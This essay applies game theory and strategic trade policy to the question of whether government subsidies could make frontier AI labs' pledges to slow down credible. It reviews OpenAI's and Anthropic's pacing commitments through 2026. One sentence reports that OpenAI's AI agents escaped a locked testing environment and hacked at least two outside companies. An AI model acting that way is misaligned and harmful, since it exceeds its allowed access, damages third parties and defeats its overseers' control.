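# Government subsidy as a commitment device for AI labs that pledge to move slowly

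## Why a pledge to move slowly is hard to believe

A commitment device is an arrangement that penalises someone for abandoning an announced course, or prevents them from doing so. A government subsidy can be one. The economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer showed in 1985 that subsidising a firm can change what its rivals expect it to do, giving it the advantage of having moved first. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, also have a commitment problem. Leaders at several of them now say that AI may advance faster than anyone can make it safe, and some labs have promised to limit how fast they advance their models' capability. Government-backed funding, whether as grants, cheap computing power, contracts, loan guarantees or equity stakes, is one conceivable way to hold labs to such promises.

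When a lab pledges to slow down, its rivals have reason to doubt it, because delay loses the lab customers and standing and nobody can enforce the pledge. Rivals who doubt the pledge won't change their plans because of it. If they believe it, they may slow down too, carry on as before, or speed up to take advantage of the delay. The pledge can make matters worse if they speed up.

### Two labs, slow or fast

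Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has precise terms for both parts of this problem. Suppose two labs, A and B, each choose a slow or fast pace. The table gives the payoff to either lab under three assumptions about the industry. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters. Each number reflects everything the lab cares about, including profit, influence and the chance of a catastrophe.

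| Own pace, rival's pace | Plain race | Shared danger | Room for one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, slow | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Slow, fast | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fast, slow | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Fast, fast | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player chooses. In the plain race, A's best response is to go fast whatever B does. If B goes slow, A gets 4 by going fast and 3 by going slow. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by going fast and 0 by going slow. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which each player's choice is a best response to the others'. The plain race has exactly one, in which both labs go fast and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both went slow. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a name reporters have applied to the real labs, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

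The second column assumes that racing is dangerous enough to reduce the value of winning, so going fast alone yields only 2. A now does best by matching its rival's speed, so both labs going slow is an equilibrium, and so is both going fast. Economists call such choices strategic complements, meaning that when one player does more, the other's best response is to do more too. The third column assumes a market with room for only one front-runner, in which two fast labs ruin each other. A then does best by going slow if its rival goes fast, and fast if its rival goes slow. These choices are strategic substitutes, meaning that the best response to a player doing more is to do less.

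So far both labs have chosen at the same time. A first mover, or Stackelberg leader, instead makes an irreversible choice that its rivals see before they choose. If there is room for one, A should go fast, because B will then back off and leave A with 4. If the danger is shared, A should go slow, because B will follow and both will get 3. In the plain race, going slow first gains A nothing, since B's best response is still to go fast. A lab that wants to go slow therefore benefits from moving first in only one of the three columns, the one with shared danger, where the labs' paces are complements.

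Announcing a slow pace does not make a lab the first mover. In the shared-danger column, the most favorable case for pledges, A gains if B goes slow, whatever A itself plans to do. A gets 3 instead of 0 if it goes slow too, and 2 instead of 1 if it goes fast. A would therefore announce that it will go slow in either case, and B knows this, so B learns little from the announcement.

A credible commitment would persuade B. This is an announced action that rivals expect to see because backing out is impossible or would leave the person who announced it worse off. Thomas Schelling developed the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to one buyer and no more than $15,000 to anyone else. The buyer can say that he will pay at most $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him, since he would still gain by paying $19,000. But the buyer could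 make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. He would then lose $2,000 by buying at $17,000, so it is in his interest to refuse, and a seller who can see the bet should take the $16,000.

The same device can make lab A's pledge believable, but it slows both labs only when they share the danger. If A must forfeit 2 to an outsider whenever it goes fast, then in the shared-danger column going slow is A's best response whatever B does, and B goes slow too. In the plain race, the forfeit makes A's pledge just as believable, but B still goes fast and A gets 0.

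A forfeit also has to depend on a fact that the outsider can establish. Economists call a fact observable if rivals can see it, and verifiable if someone can prove it to a court or an auditor, so that payment can depend on it. Suppose lab A promises lab B not to use its newest model in its own research for two weeks, and B hears from a former A engineer that A broke the promise after three days. B can change its own plans in response, but to collect any money it needs records that would satisfy a judge.

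### What the labs have promised

OpenAI made the earliest of the major promises on pace in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles. The company was worried about a race in the last stage before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details in case-by-case agreements, with "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

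OpenAI's pledge to stop competing and help a value-aligned rival that was close to building AGI is about as strong as a pledge on pace can get, but its conditions were loose. Only OpenAI could decide whether a rival was value-aligned and close enough, so no rival could hold it to the promise. It also named no penalty for staying in the race. *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the pledge, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, among the features of OpenAI's structure that should align its incentives with a good outcome. Euronews (2026) reported in April 2026 that OpenAI would no longer step aside in this way.

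Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, made a more specific pledge in September 2023, when it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic 2023). The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous their abilities were and set safeguards for each level. The company committed to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could scale faster than it could meet the safeguards. It would test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for improvements in method) and also every three months. If a test showed warning signs and the next level's safeguards were not ready, training would stop while staff analysed the risk. If they confirmed that the model was close to the next level, training would not resume until containment measures were in place.

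Anthropic's promise to pause generally applied regardless of what rivals did. The company wrote in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' language models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, when Anthropic might loosen the restrictions after consulting governments. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the whole policy.

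The enforcement Anthropic described was internal. A Responsible Scaling Officer would report to the board every quarter and note any deficiencies, and staff would have a way to report non-compliance. The board could also amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. A rival weighing the pledge in 2023 would have seen a detailed promise and a sensible testing schedule, but also that Anthropic could release itself from the pledge without any outsider's consent.

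The pledge lasted through three smaller revisions and ended with version 3.0 in February 2026, which *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes as a substantial update. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in an accompanying post. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. By the time slower laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were already available. Second, governments had moved slowly and had come to put competitiveness first. Third, one company might not be able to build the safeguards for the higher levels alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, on protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained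 model), which called the strictest security standard "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. It was declining to promise that it would move slowly while others moved fast, which is the second row of the table.

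Anthropic's remaining promises to delay cover two cases. If it has, or is about to have, a model that could greatly accelerate research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches them. The second promise is a best response under shared danger. Both promises depend on what Anthropic believes about its competitors, and the company warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies.

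Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* deals with breaches through internal reports, notice to the board in serious cases, and an outside review roughly once a year. The review covers whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether the outcome was safe. Version 3.4, from July 2026, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. This line states an attitude, so it would be hard to breach.

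The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought the February change broke its commitments, and that some had stopped giving any weight to labs' safety promises. That last conclusion seems too strong. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better safeguards against misuse for weapons, which it switched on in May 2025, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. But Anthropic also says it built those safeguards at a reasonable cost. It kept the policy while compliance was manageable and rewrote it before the harder requirements took effect. A rival who had assumed in 2023 that Anthropic would keep its word only while doing so was easy would have predicted about the same thing.

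### Calls to slow down together

For most of 2026 the labs and their staff talked about slowing down together. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow development of new frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training, and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adjust.

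A week later, lab employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. The signatories included senior executives, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They wanted Washington to back international work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development, arguing that competition puts heavy pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. They made no promises about their employers' pace and did not ask for a change in it at the time, so the letter contained no commitment that anyone could break. It is better read as testimony from inside the labs that a promise by one lab alone would be hard to keep.

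The lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety wanted something firmer. In a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) posted in early September, they called on the labs to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing.

Anthropic's chief executive answered part of that call the same month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that labs must slow the rate at which they improve their models, though without halting training. He proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the first, giving outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, ongoing access like that of an employee. The second, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, would require cooperation from the rest of the industry and, because some forms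 of coordination are legally difficult, from the government. The third was coordination with authoritarian states. Giving evaluators access does not limit the pace of development, but Amodei called it the key step for making any promise about pace verifiable. The earlier pledges lacked such verification. Anthropic's commitment is voluntary, and the penalty for withdrawing the access would be reputational.

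By the time of Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, the evaluators had started work, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated similar steps across the industry. Amodei now outlined legislation that would include a speed limit on AI's improvement of itself, and added two measures on pace that Anthropic was taking alone. (OpenAI's leaders proposed their own limits, on capability, the same day.)

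The first measure is a waiting period: for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributed the difference to pressure on labs to keep up in the race and satisfy investors; Anthropic had listed its shares on the stock market earlier that month. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer grossly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his own view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the critical level of capability. At 14 days each, the waits would total twelve weeks. The measure is also weak as a commitment because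 Anthropic adopted it "as an experiment" and can end it without breaking its word. Rivals also cannot easily tell from outside what a lab is doing with an unreleased model.

The second measure had already begun. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if progress on safety and security fell short. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's argument that six weeks is a "very substantial" delay because the leading American labs are seldom more than a few months apart. If a few months means three, the delay uses up half of a typical lead. This is better evidence of intent than any of the promises, since the company was already giving up time. The delay was poor strategy for a first mover, though, because a rival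 that learned of it on 30 November had already made its plans for that month.

Breaking a pledge does have consequences for a lab. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and a lab that drops such practices presumably loses some of the people they attracted. Outsiders can't easily measure how much this restrains a company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes does not. Schelling's buyer stood to lose $5,000 to someone who would collect it, but none of the pledges on pace since 2018 has given an outsider a comparable claim on the lab.

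Public money might help in three ways. It could change a lab's marginal incentives, making additional speed less profitable or additional care more profitable. It could help a safety-minded lab gain a lead over its rivals, so that the lab could do safety work without falling behind. Or it could come with a contract under which the lab loses money if it moves faster than it promised.

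## How a subsidy gives a firm a first mover's advantage

Governments often subsidise firms that compete abroad, and rival governments often object. Trade economists in the early 1980s had trouble explaining either. Their standard theory assumed perfect competition, in which many small firms sell at cost, so an export subsidy only lets foreigners buy a country's goods for less than they cost to make. Brander and Spencer (1984), in *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry*, the working paper that became their 1985 article, summed up the usual view that if foreigners wish to subsidise what we buy from them, "so much the better for us".

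The explanation starts with industries that have only a few firms, each of which can charge more than its costs. A country gains when its own firm makes more of these profitable sales and a foreign firm makes fewer. A subsidy can shift these sales because it changes how much the foreign firm expects the home firm to produce. Economists call the field that grew out of this idea strategic trade policy. Spencer and Brander (2008), in *Strategic trade policy*, point out that "strategic" here refers to firms whose profits depend on each other's decisions and has no military meaning.

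### Two firms and a third market

In the model, a home firm and a foreign firm make identical products and sell all of them in a third country. Since nobody in the home country buys the product, the home country's gain is its firm's profit minus the cost of the subsidy. The home government moves first and announces a subsidy on each unit its firm exports. Both firms see the announcement and then choose their quantities at the same time, which economists call Cournot competition. The price settles at the level where buyers take everything on offer.

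Suppose both firms have the same unit cost, and the margin (price minus unit cost) is 12 minus the two firms' total output. If the home firm makes *x* units and the foreign firm makes *y*, the home firm earns *x*(12 − *x* − *y*). One more unit brings in the margin, but it also lowers the price by 1 on the *x* units the firm was already selling. The firm should therefore expand until the margin equals its own output, which gives the best response

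*x* = (12 − *y*) / 2.

The foreign firm's best response is *y* = (12 − *x*) / 2. Each firm produces less when it expects the other to produce more, so the quantities are strategic substitutes. The only pair of quantities that satisfies both equations is *x* = 4 and *y* = 4. The margin is then 4, and each firm earns 16.

Now suppose the home firm can fix its output first, and the foreign firm sees that output before choosing its own. If the home firm picks *x*, the foreign firm will make (12 − *x*) / 2, and the margin will also be (12 − *x*) / 2. The home firm then earns *x*(12 − *x*) / 2, which is highest when *x* is 6. The foreign firm makes 3, the margin falls to 3, and the home firm earns 18 while the foreign firm earns 9.

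If the foreign firm still made 4 units, raising output from 4 to 6 would reduce the home firm's profit from 16 to 12. But the foreign firm cuts its output to 3, which raises the margin by 1 on each of the home firm's six units and brings the home firm's profit to 18. All of the gain comes from that cut, so if the home firm had no foreign rival, the best subsidy would be zero.

### Why the subsidy works when an announcement does not

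In Brander and Spencer's model neither firm can move first. The home firm could still announce that it will make 6. If the foreign firm believed this and planned to make 3, the home firm's best response would be 4.5, which earns 20.25 instead of the 18 it would earn by making 6. The home firm would therefore like to announce 6 and then make 4.5. The foreign firm can work this out, so it ignores the announcement and makes 4, and the home firm's best response is then to make 4 too.

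A subsidy of 3 per unit makes 6 the home firm's best response to 3. The firm now earns the margin plus 3 on each unit, so its best response becomes

*x* = (12 + 3 − *y*) / 2,

which is 1.5 units higher than before at every level of *y*. On a graph the whole best-response line shifts outward. The foreign firm's line stays where it was, but the foreign firm now expects more output from its rival and cuts its own. The two lines cross at 6 and 3, exactly where they would have ended up with the home firm as first mover.

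If the home firm went back on its announcement and made 4.5 units, it would gain 2.25 in the market and lose 4.5 in subsidy. Like Schelling's house buyer after his bet, the firm would lose more than it gained by breaking its word.

The table shows what happens at other rates of subsidy. The home country's gain is the firm's profit minus the cost of the subsidy.

| Subsidy per unit | Home output | Foreign output | Home firm's profit | Cost of subsidy | Home country's gain | Foreign firm's profit |
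|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 25 | 7.5 | 17.5 | 12.25 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 36 | 18 | 18 | 9 |
| 4.5 | 7 | 2.5 | 49 | 31.5 | 17.5 | 6.25 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 64 | 48 | 16 | 4 |

At the best rate, taxpayers pay 18, the firm's shareholders gain 20, and the country is better off by 2. A subsidy of 6 leaves the country no better off than no subsidy, because the extra output drives the price down so far. The firm's owners would still profit greatly from it, so they have good reason to ask for more than the country should give.

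The payment has this effect only because it grows with output. Suppose the government instead gave the firm a lump sum of 18, however much it produced. An extra unit would then be worth no more to the firm than it was without the subsidy, so both the firm and its rival would still make 4. The payment would only transfer 18 from taxpayers to the firm's shareholders.

The foreign firm never sees the home firm's output before choosing its own. In the survey *Strategic Trade Policy*, Brander (1995) notes that the "reaction" in a best response is notional, a way of describing how a firm thinks through its choice. But the foreign firm does need to know the subsidy rate, and enough about costs and demand to calculate what a subsidized firm will do. It can confirm a published rate much more easily than a rival's intentions.

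### The general case

The result does not depend on these particular numbers. Let *p* be the price, which falls as total output rises, let *p′* be the slope of that relationship (a negative number), and let *c* be the home firm's unit cost. With a subsidy of *s* per unit, the home firm's profit is

π = *xp* − *cx* + *sx*.

The firm chooses *x* so that a little more output would add nothing to its profit:

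*p* + *xp′* − *c* + *s* = 0.

The foreign firm solves the same problem without the subsidy *s*. Brander and Spencer differentiate both conditions to find how the two outputs change as the subsidy rises. Home output always rises, and foreign output falls if an increase in one firm's output lowers the other's marginal revenue, the extra income from selling one more unit. This condition makes the quantities strategic substitutes. It holds for the straight-line demand in the example and for most other plausible kinds of demand.

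The country's gain is π − *sx*. The subsidy cancels out, leaving *xp* − *cx*, so the government is trying to maximise exactly what the firm would try to maximise with no subsidy. It can still do better than the firm because the firm takes *y* as given, while the government, choosing earlier, takes account of the fall in *y* that its subsidy will cause. Writing d*x*/d*s* and d*y*/d*s* for the change in each output as the subsidy rises, the change in the country's gain is

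*xp′*(d*y*/d*s*) − *s*(d*x*/d*s*).

When the subsidy is zero, the second term disappears. The first is positive, because *p′* and d*y*/d*s* are both negative. A small subsidy therefore always helps the country. The best subsidy is the one at which the whole expression equals zero:

*s* = *xp′*(d*y*/d*x*).

Here d*y*/d*x* is the slope of the foreign firm's best response. In the example, *p′* is −1 and the slope is −½, so the best subsidy is half the home firm's output, or 3 when output is 6.

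A first mover with no subsidy would choose *x* to satisfy

*p* + *xp′* − *c* + *xp′*(d*y*/d*x*) = 0.

The last term appears because a first mover anticipates its rival's response. This term equals the best subsidy, so a subsidised firm that moves at the same time as its rival solves the same equation as an unsubsidised firm that moves first, and produces the same quantity. Brander summarises this by saying that the government converts its own first-mover advantage into one for the firm.

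His survey also gives a formula for the best subsidy when demand is a straight line and the firms' costs differ. It implies that a firm with lower costs should get a larger subsidy. In the example, the best subsidy would be 4 if the home firm's unit cost were 2 lower than its rival's, but only 2 if it were 2 higher. A government that follows this logic backs the firm already ahead, which is seldom the one asking most urgently for help.

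### Why the rival believes the government

With a subsidy, the foreign firm has to trust the home government rather than the home firm. Spencer and Brander's 2008 article illustrates this with an aircraft market that has room for only one producer. Boeing or Airbus would earn 50 if it entered alone, and each would lose 5 if both entered. Without intervention, either firm might end up with the market. If Europe commits to paying Airbus 6 to enter, Airbus earns 1 if Boeing enters too and 56 if Boeing stays out, so it will enter in either case. Boeing can see this and stays out. Europe nets 50 after paying the subsidy, but the subsidy has no effect if Boeing doubts that Europe will pay it.

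Brander and Spencer assume that firms believe the government. In a footnote they say that they do not model why governments can act first, but suggest that a government may have a reputation it wants to keep. Spencer and Brander (1983), in *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy*, defend the assumption more fully. They argue that governments are slow to change a tax or subsidy rate once it is set, which helps when they want others to rely on it. Governments also set many other taxes and subsidies, so breaking one promise would damage their credibility elsewhere. Spencer and Brander also report a referee's remark that their model would not fit a state that takes its orders from a corporation.

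These are reasons to expect governments to be more credible than firms, but they don't remove the temptation to go back on a subsidy. In Brander's example, intervention raises the country's payoff from 0 to 2. Once both firms have made their choices, the government could raise the payoff to 3 by cancelling the policy. But firms that expected the cancellation would behave as if the policy did not exist, and the payoff would return to 0.

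### When both governments subsidise

The foreign government can also subsidize its firm. In the worked example, if it pays *s*\* per unit, the home government's best subsidy is 3 − *s*\*/4, and the foreign government's best reply has the same form. Each subsidy is the best reply to the other only when both governments pay 2.4 per unit. Each firm then makes 4.8 units, the margin falls to 2.4, and each country nets 11.52, compared with 16 without subsidies.

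If one government withdrew its subsidy while the other kept paying 2.4, its country's gain would fall from 11.52 to 10.24. If it alone paid 2.4, its country would gain 17.92. Each government therefore does better by subsidising, whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma of the plain race.

Each firm earns 23.04, including the subsidy, when both governments subsidise, compared with 16 when neither does, so the firms have no reason to lobby for an agreement to end the subsidies. Buyers in the third country also benefit, because the price is 1.6 lower. Taxpayers in both subsidising countries lose.

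The two countries would do best together by taxing exports. With a tax of 3 per unit, each firm would make 3 units, the margin would rise to 6, and each country would collect 18 in profit and tax revenue. The firms would then produce as much as a two-member cartel would. Brander and Spencer assume that the countries cannot make a binding agreement to do this. Even under a more modest deal to stop subsidising, each side would have a reason to cheat, so they expected international rules against subsidies, such as those of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), to need regular reinforcement. In their 2008 article, Spencer and Brander are slightly more hopeful, because if the governments face the same choice repeatedly, one may hold back now in the hope that the other will do so later.

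### Subsidising research instead of exports

The 1983 paper is a closer parallel to AI labs because its subsidy goes to research and development (R&D). Spencer and Brander had in mind cases such as Japanese and French support for robotics in car assembly. They also thought R&D subsidies were more relevant in practice than export subsidies, which GATT restricted. In their model, the government first sets a subsidy per unit of R&D, then two firms choose how much R&D to do, and finally the firms choose their outputs. R&D lowers a firm's unit cost, with diminishing returns.

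R&D commits a firm to higher output even without a subsidy, because a firm that has already paid to lower its costs will want to sell more. Its rival knows this and plans to sell less. Both firms therefore do more R&D than they need to produce their output as cheaply as possible. Each would like its rival to expect even more R&D from it, but Spencer and Brander remark that a firm cannot achieve this by announcing that it is subsidising its own R&D, since that would not make the extra research profitable.

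A subsidy makes it profitable for the home firm to do more R&D. The foreign firm then does less, as long as the two firms' R&D levels are strategic substitutes, which Spencer and Brander regard as the normal case. The best subsidy rate equals the profit the home firm gains from its rival's cutback for each extra unit of its own R&D. At that rate, the home firm does as much R&D as it would if it could choose first.

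To extend the earlier example, suppose a firm must spend 10*k*²/9 on research to lower its unit cost by *k*, a formula that gives convenient numbers. With no subsidy, each firm lowers its unit cost by 3, spends 10 on research, makes 5 units and earns 15. (The cheapest way to make 5 units would be to lower the unit cost by only 2.25.) Each firm earned 16 when neither could do research, so being able to innovate leaves both slightly worse off. The next table compares this outcome with three others. Gains are net of research spending and any subsidy, and include any tax revenue.

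| Policy | Cut in unit cost, home and foreign | Research spending, home and foreign | Country's gain, home and foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 3 and 3 | 10 and 10 | 15 and 15 |
| Home government pays one seventh of its firm's research bill | 4.1 and 2.6 | 18.7 and 7.7 | 15.6 and 11.6 |
| Both governments pay one fifth | 4 and 4 | 17.8 and 17.8 | 10.7 and 10.7 |
| Both governments tax research at 100 per cent | 1.3 and 1.3 | 2 and 2 | 17.8 and 17.8 |

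The best rate for a government that subsidises alone is one seventh. The subsidy costs the home government about 2.7, nearly doubles the home firm's research spending, and cuts the foreign firm's by almost a quarter. The home country gains only 0.6 on net, while the foreign country loses 3.4. If both governments subsidise, each pays a larger share than either would have chosen alone, and both countries lose more than a quarter of what they had. The best joint policy is to tax research. Spencer and Brander show that this holds in their model generally, as long as the only instrument is a subsidy or tax on R&D.

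If governments can subsidise exports as well as R&D, each does best to subsidise exports and tax R&D. The export subsidy wins the firm its larger market share, and the tax stops it from spending more on research than its output requires. Spencer and Brander were trying to explain why governments behave as they do, and they insist that they are not recommending these policies. They warn that raising a dollar in taxes may cost the economy much more than a dollar.

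Subsidised research need not leave everyone worse off, because firms can learn from one another. The survey *Oligopoly and Trade* (Leahy and Neary, 2010) extends the model to many countries and allows one firm's research to benefit its rivals. If these spillovers are strong enough, more research by one firm raises the other firms' profits, and governments acting separately subsidise too little. If spillovers are weak and the firms compete intensely, governments subsidise too much, as in the table. *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* (2026) adds products that become more useful as more people adopt them. Innovation subsidies then benefit both countries in some cases, but in others the home country still gains at the foreign country's expense.

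Leahy and Neary also find that the case for subsidising investment is more robust than the case for subsidising exports, which becomes a case for taxing them when firms compete on price. The two authors count spending that improves a product as investment, as well as spending that makes it cheaper to produce. This makes their finding relevant to AI, where much of the research goes into making models more capable.

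Like the firms in the 1983 model, AI labs spend heavily on research before they know what they will sell. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on computing power for R&D and $2.7 billion on computing power for serving customers. R&D computing was also the largest expense at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, in the parts of 2025 that their stock-market filings cover. Most R&D computing does not go into the final training of a model that customers will use. Epoch AI explains that a company at the frontier has many plausible directions to explore and has to pay for experiments to find out which ideas work.

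The sums have grown quickly since then. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, though this figure includes the cost of serving customers. If a lab's research bill were half that size, a government that paid one seventh of it would owe about $700 million a quarter. Spencer and Brander thought an R&D subsidy was easier to promise than an export subsidy because the research phase was fairly short, so the government would not have to pay for long. But frontier labs start work on the next model as soon as they finish the last, so a government that wanted to influence their rivals' plans would have to convince those rivals that it would keep paying through several generations of models.

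## The conditions the subsidy result depends on

In the worked example, the best export subsidy leaves the country with 18 instead of 16. That gain depends on five assumptions: the rival cuts back when the subsidised firm expands; the government acts before the firms do and keeps its word; no firm enters or leaves the market; anyone can count the output and see the subsidy; and a dollar of public money costs the country no more than a dollar. Economists have since dropped these assumptions one at a time, and in several cases the best policy became a tax or no intervention.

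### Firms that compete on price

Many firms set a price and sell whatever customers order (Bertrand competition) instead of choosing quantities as in the Cournot model. Eaton and Grossman (1986) showed in *Optimal trade and industrial policy under oligopoly* that when firms compete this way, the government should generally tax exports instead of subsidizing them.

Suppose buyers in the third country always want 8 units in total. Each firm sells 4 if their prices are equal, and loses one unit to its rival for every 1 by which it charges more. Let *p* and *r* be the home and foreign firms' prices, less their unit cost. The home firm earns *p*(4 − *p* + *r*), and its best response is

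*p* = (4 + *r*) / 2.

Each firm charges more when it expects its rival to charge more, so the prices are strategic complements. In equilibrium both firms charge 4, sell 4 and earn 16, as they did in the quantity example.

If the home firm could fix its price first, it would choose 6. The foreign firm would then charge 5, and the home firm would sell only 3 units but earn 18. Announcing a price of 6 won't achieve this, because the home firm's best response to 5 is 4.5, and the foreign firm knows it. A tax of 3 per unit makes 6 the best response. The firm then keeps 9, the government collects 9, and the country has its 18. (The foreign firm does better still, with 25.)

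The next table shows the home country's gain when its government applies each policy to each kind of competition.

| How the firms compete | No policy | Subsidy of 3 per unit | Tax of 3 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| They choose quantities | 16 | 18 | 10 |
| They choose prices | 16 | 10 | 18 |

A government that guesses wrong about how the firms compete loses 6, three times what it would gain by guessing right. Brander adds in his survey that price competition may be just as plausible a description of a real industry as quantity competition, and that it is hard to know which model fits a given case. Eaton and Grossman also found an intermediate case, in which each firm correctly anticipates how its rival's output will change with its own, and the government's best policy is not to intervene in trade.

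Brander gives a general rule for whether a government should encourage or discourage any activity a firm might choose, including research. The answer depends on whether the rival's activity helps or hurts the home firm, and on whether the rival does more or less of it when the home firm does more. When firms choose output, the rival's output hurts the home firm, and the rival produces less when the home firm produces more, so the government should encourage output. When firms choose prices, a high rival price helps the home firm, and the rival raises its price when the home firm does, so the government should encourage high prices by taxing exports. If the rival's activity hurts the home firm and the rival does more of it when the home firm does more, the government should discourage the activity.

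Brander describes a firm as making a threat when it wants others to believe its stated output, and a promise when it wants them to believe it will keep its price high. A lab's pledge to move slowly resembles the promise, because the lab offers to compete less hard and hopes its rivals will do the same.

The case for research subsidies is more robust partly because of a result from Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger, which Brander reports. They treated the results of R&D as uncertain and found that R&D levels were strategic substitutes under both kinds of competition, provided that research lowered a firm's expected costs without changing how widely the results could vary. This condition may well fail in frontier AI, where a research programme can yield a much better method or nothing. If research does change the spread of results, the best policy also depends on other factors.

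### Firms that commit before the government does

Neary and Leahy (2000), in *Strategic Trade and Industrial Policy Towards Dynamic Oligopolies*, question whether governments are better at committing than firms. Firms commit when they spend on capacity, advertising or research. The firms a government hopes to influence may not believe its promises, even if the government believes them itself and has never broken one.

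Neary and Leahy find that the best subsidy is zero if the home firm can commit as well as its government can. In the quantity example, a home firm that can fix its output first chooses 6 without a subsidy, and the government cannot improve on that.

The foreign government may still want to intervene. *Market Structure and the Demand for Free Trade* (Balboa, Daughety and Reinganum, 2001) studies two governments that set subsidies before one firm moves and the other follows. The leader's government does best by neither taxing nor subsidising, whatever the other government does, while the follower's government prefers to subsidise. With the numbers used here, the follower's government would pay 4 per unit, and the leader would then produce 4 units and the follower 6. Compared with no subsidy from either government, the gain to the leader's country would fall from 18 to 8, and the gain to the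 follower's country would rise from 9 to 12.

The leading firm might therefore do better by giving up its lead before the governments act. Both governments would then pay 2.4 per unit, as in the earlier case of two subsidising governments, and the firm would earn 23.04 instead of 8. Balboa and colleagues find that a firm that could lead chooses not to when firms compete in quantities, but that one firm does lead when they compete in prices and sell substitutes.

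A government might also be able to promise this year's subsidy but not next year's. The firm then has a reason to invest more than it otherwise would, because investment lowers its costs and the best export subsidy is larger for a firm with lower costs. Neary and Leahy conclude that, under quantity competition, a government that foresees this should tax the early investment, or at least subsidise it less.

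Some firms act before the government has decided on a subsidy. Brander's survey describes how Carmichael (1987) and then Gruenspecht (1988) modelled this case. Carmichael cited a former chairman of the US Export-Import Bank, which helps finance foreign purchases of American goods. The former chairman had told Congress that exporters such as Boeing set their prices before the bank decided how much to subsidise the sale.

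Once the firms have set their prices, the government chooses the price to buyers that would bring the country the most, and pays the difference. Suppose that price is 10. If a firm has listed its product at 12, the government pays 2, and if the firm has listed it at 15, the government pays 5. The firm can foresee this, so it would raise its list price without limit, and Carmichael had to assume a cap on the mark-up to get an answer. Gruenspecht assumed instead that each dollar of public money costs the country more than a dollar, which restrains the government a little. If each dollar costs the country 1.25, the government covers 90 cents of every extra dollar on the list price.

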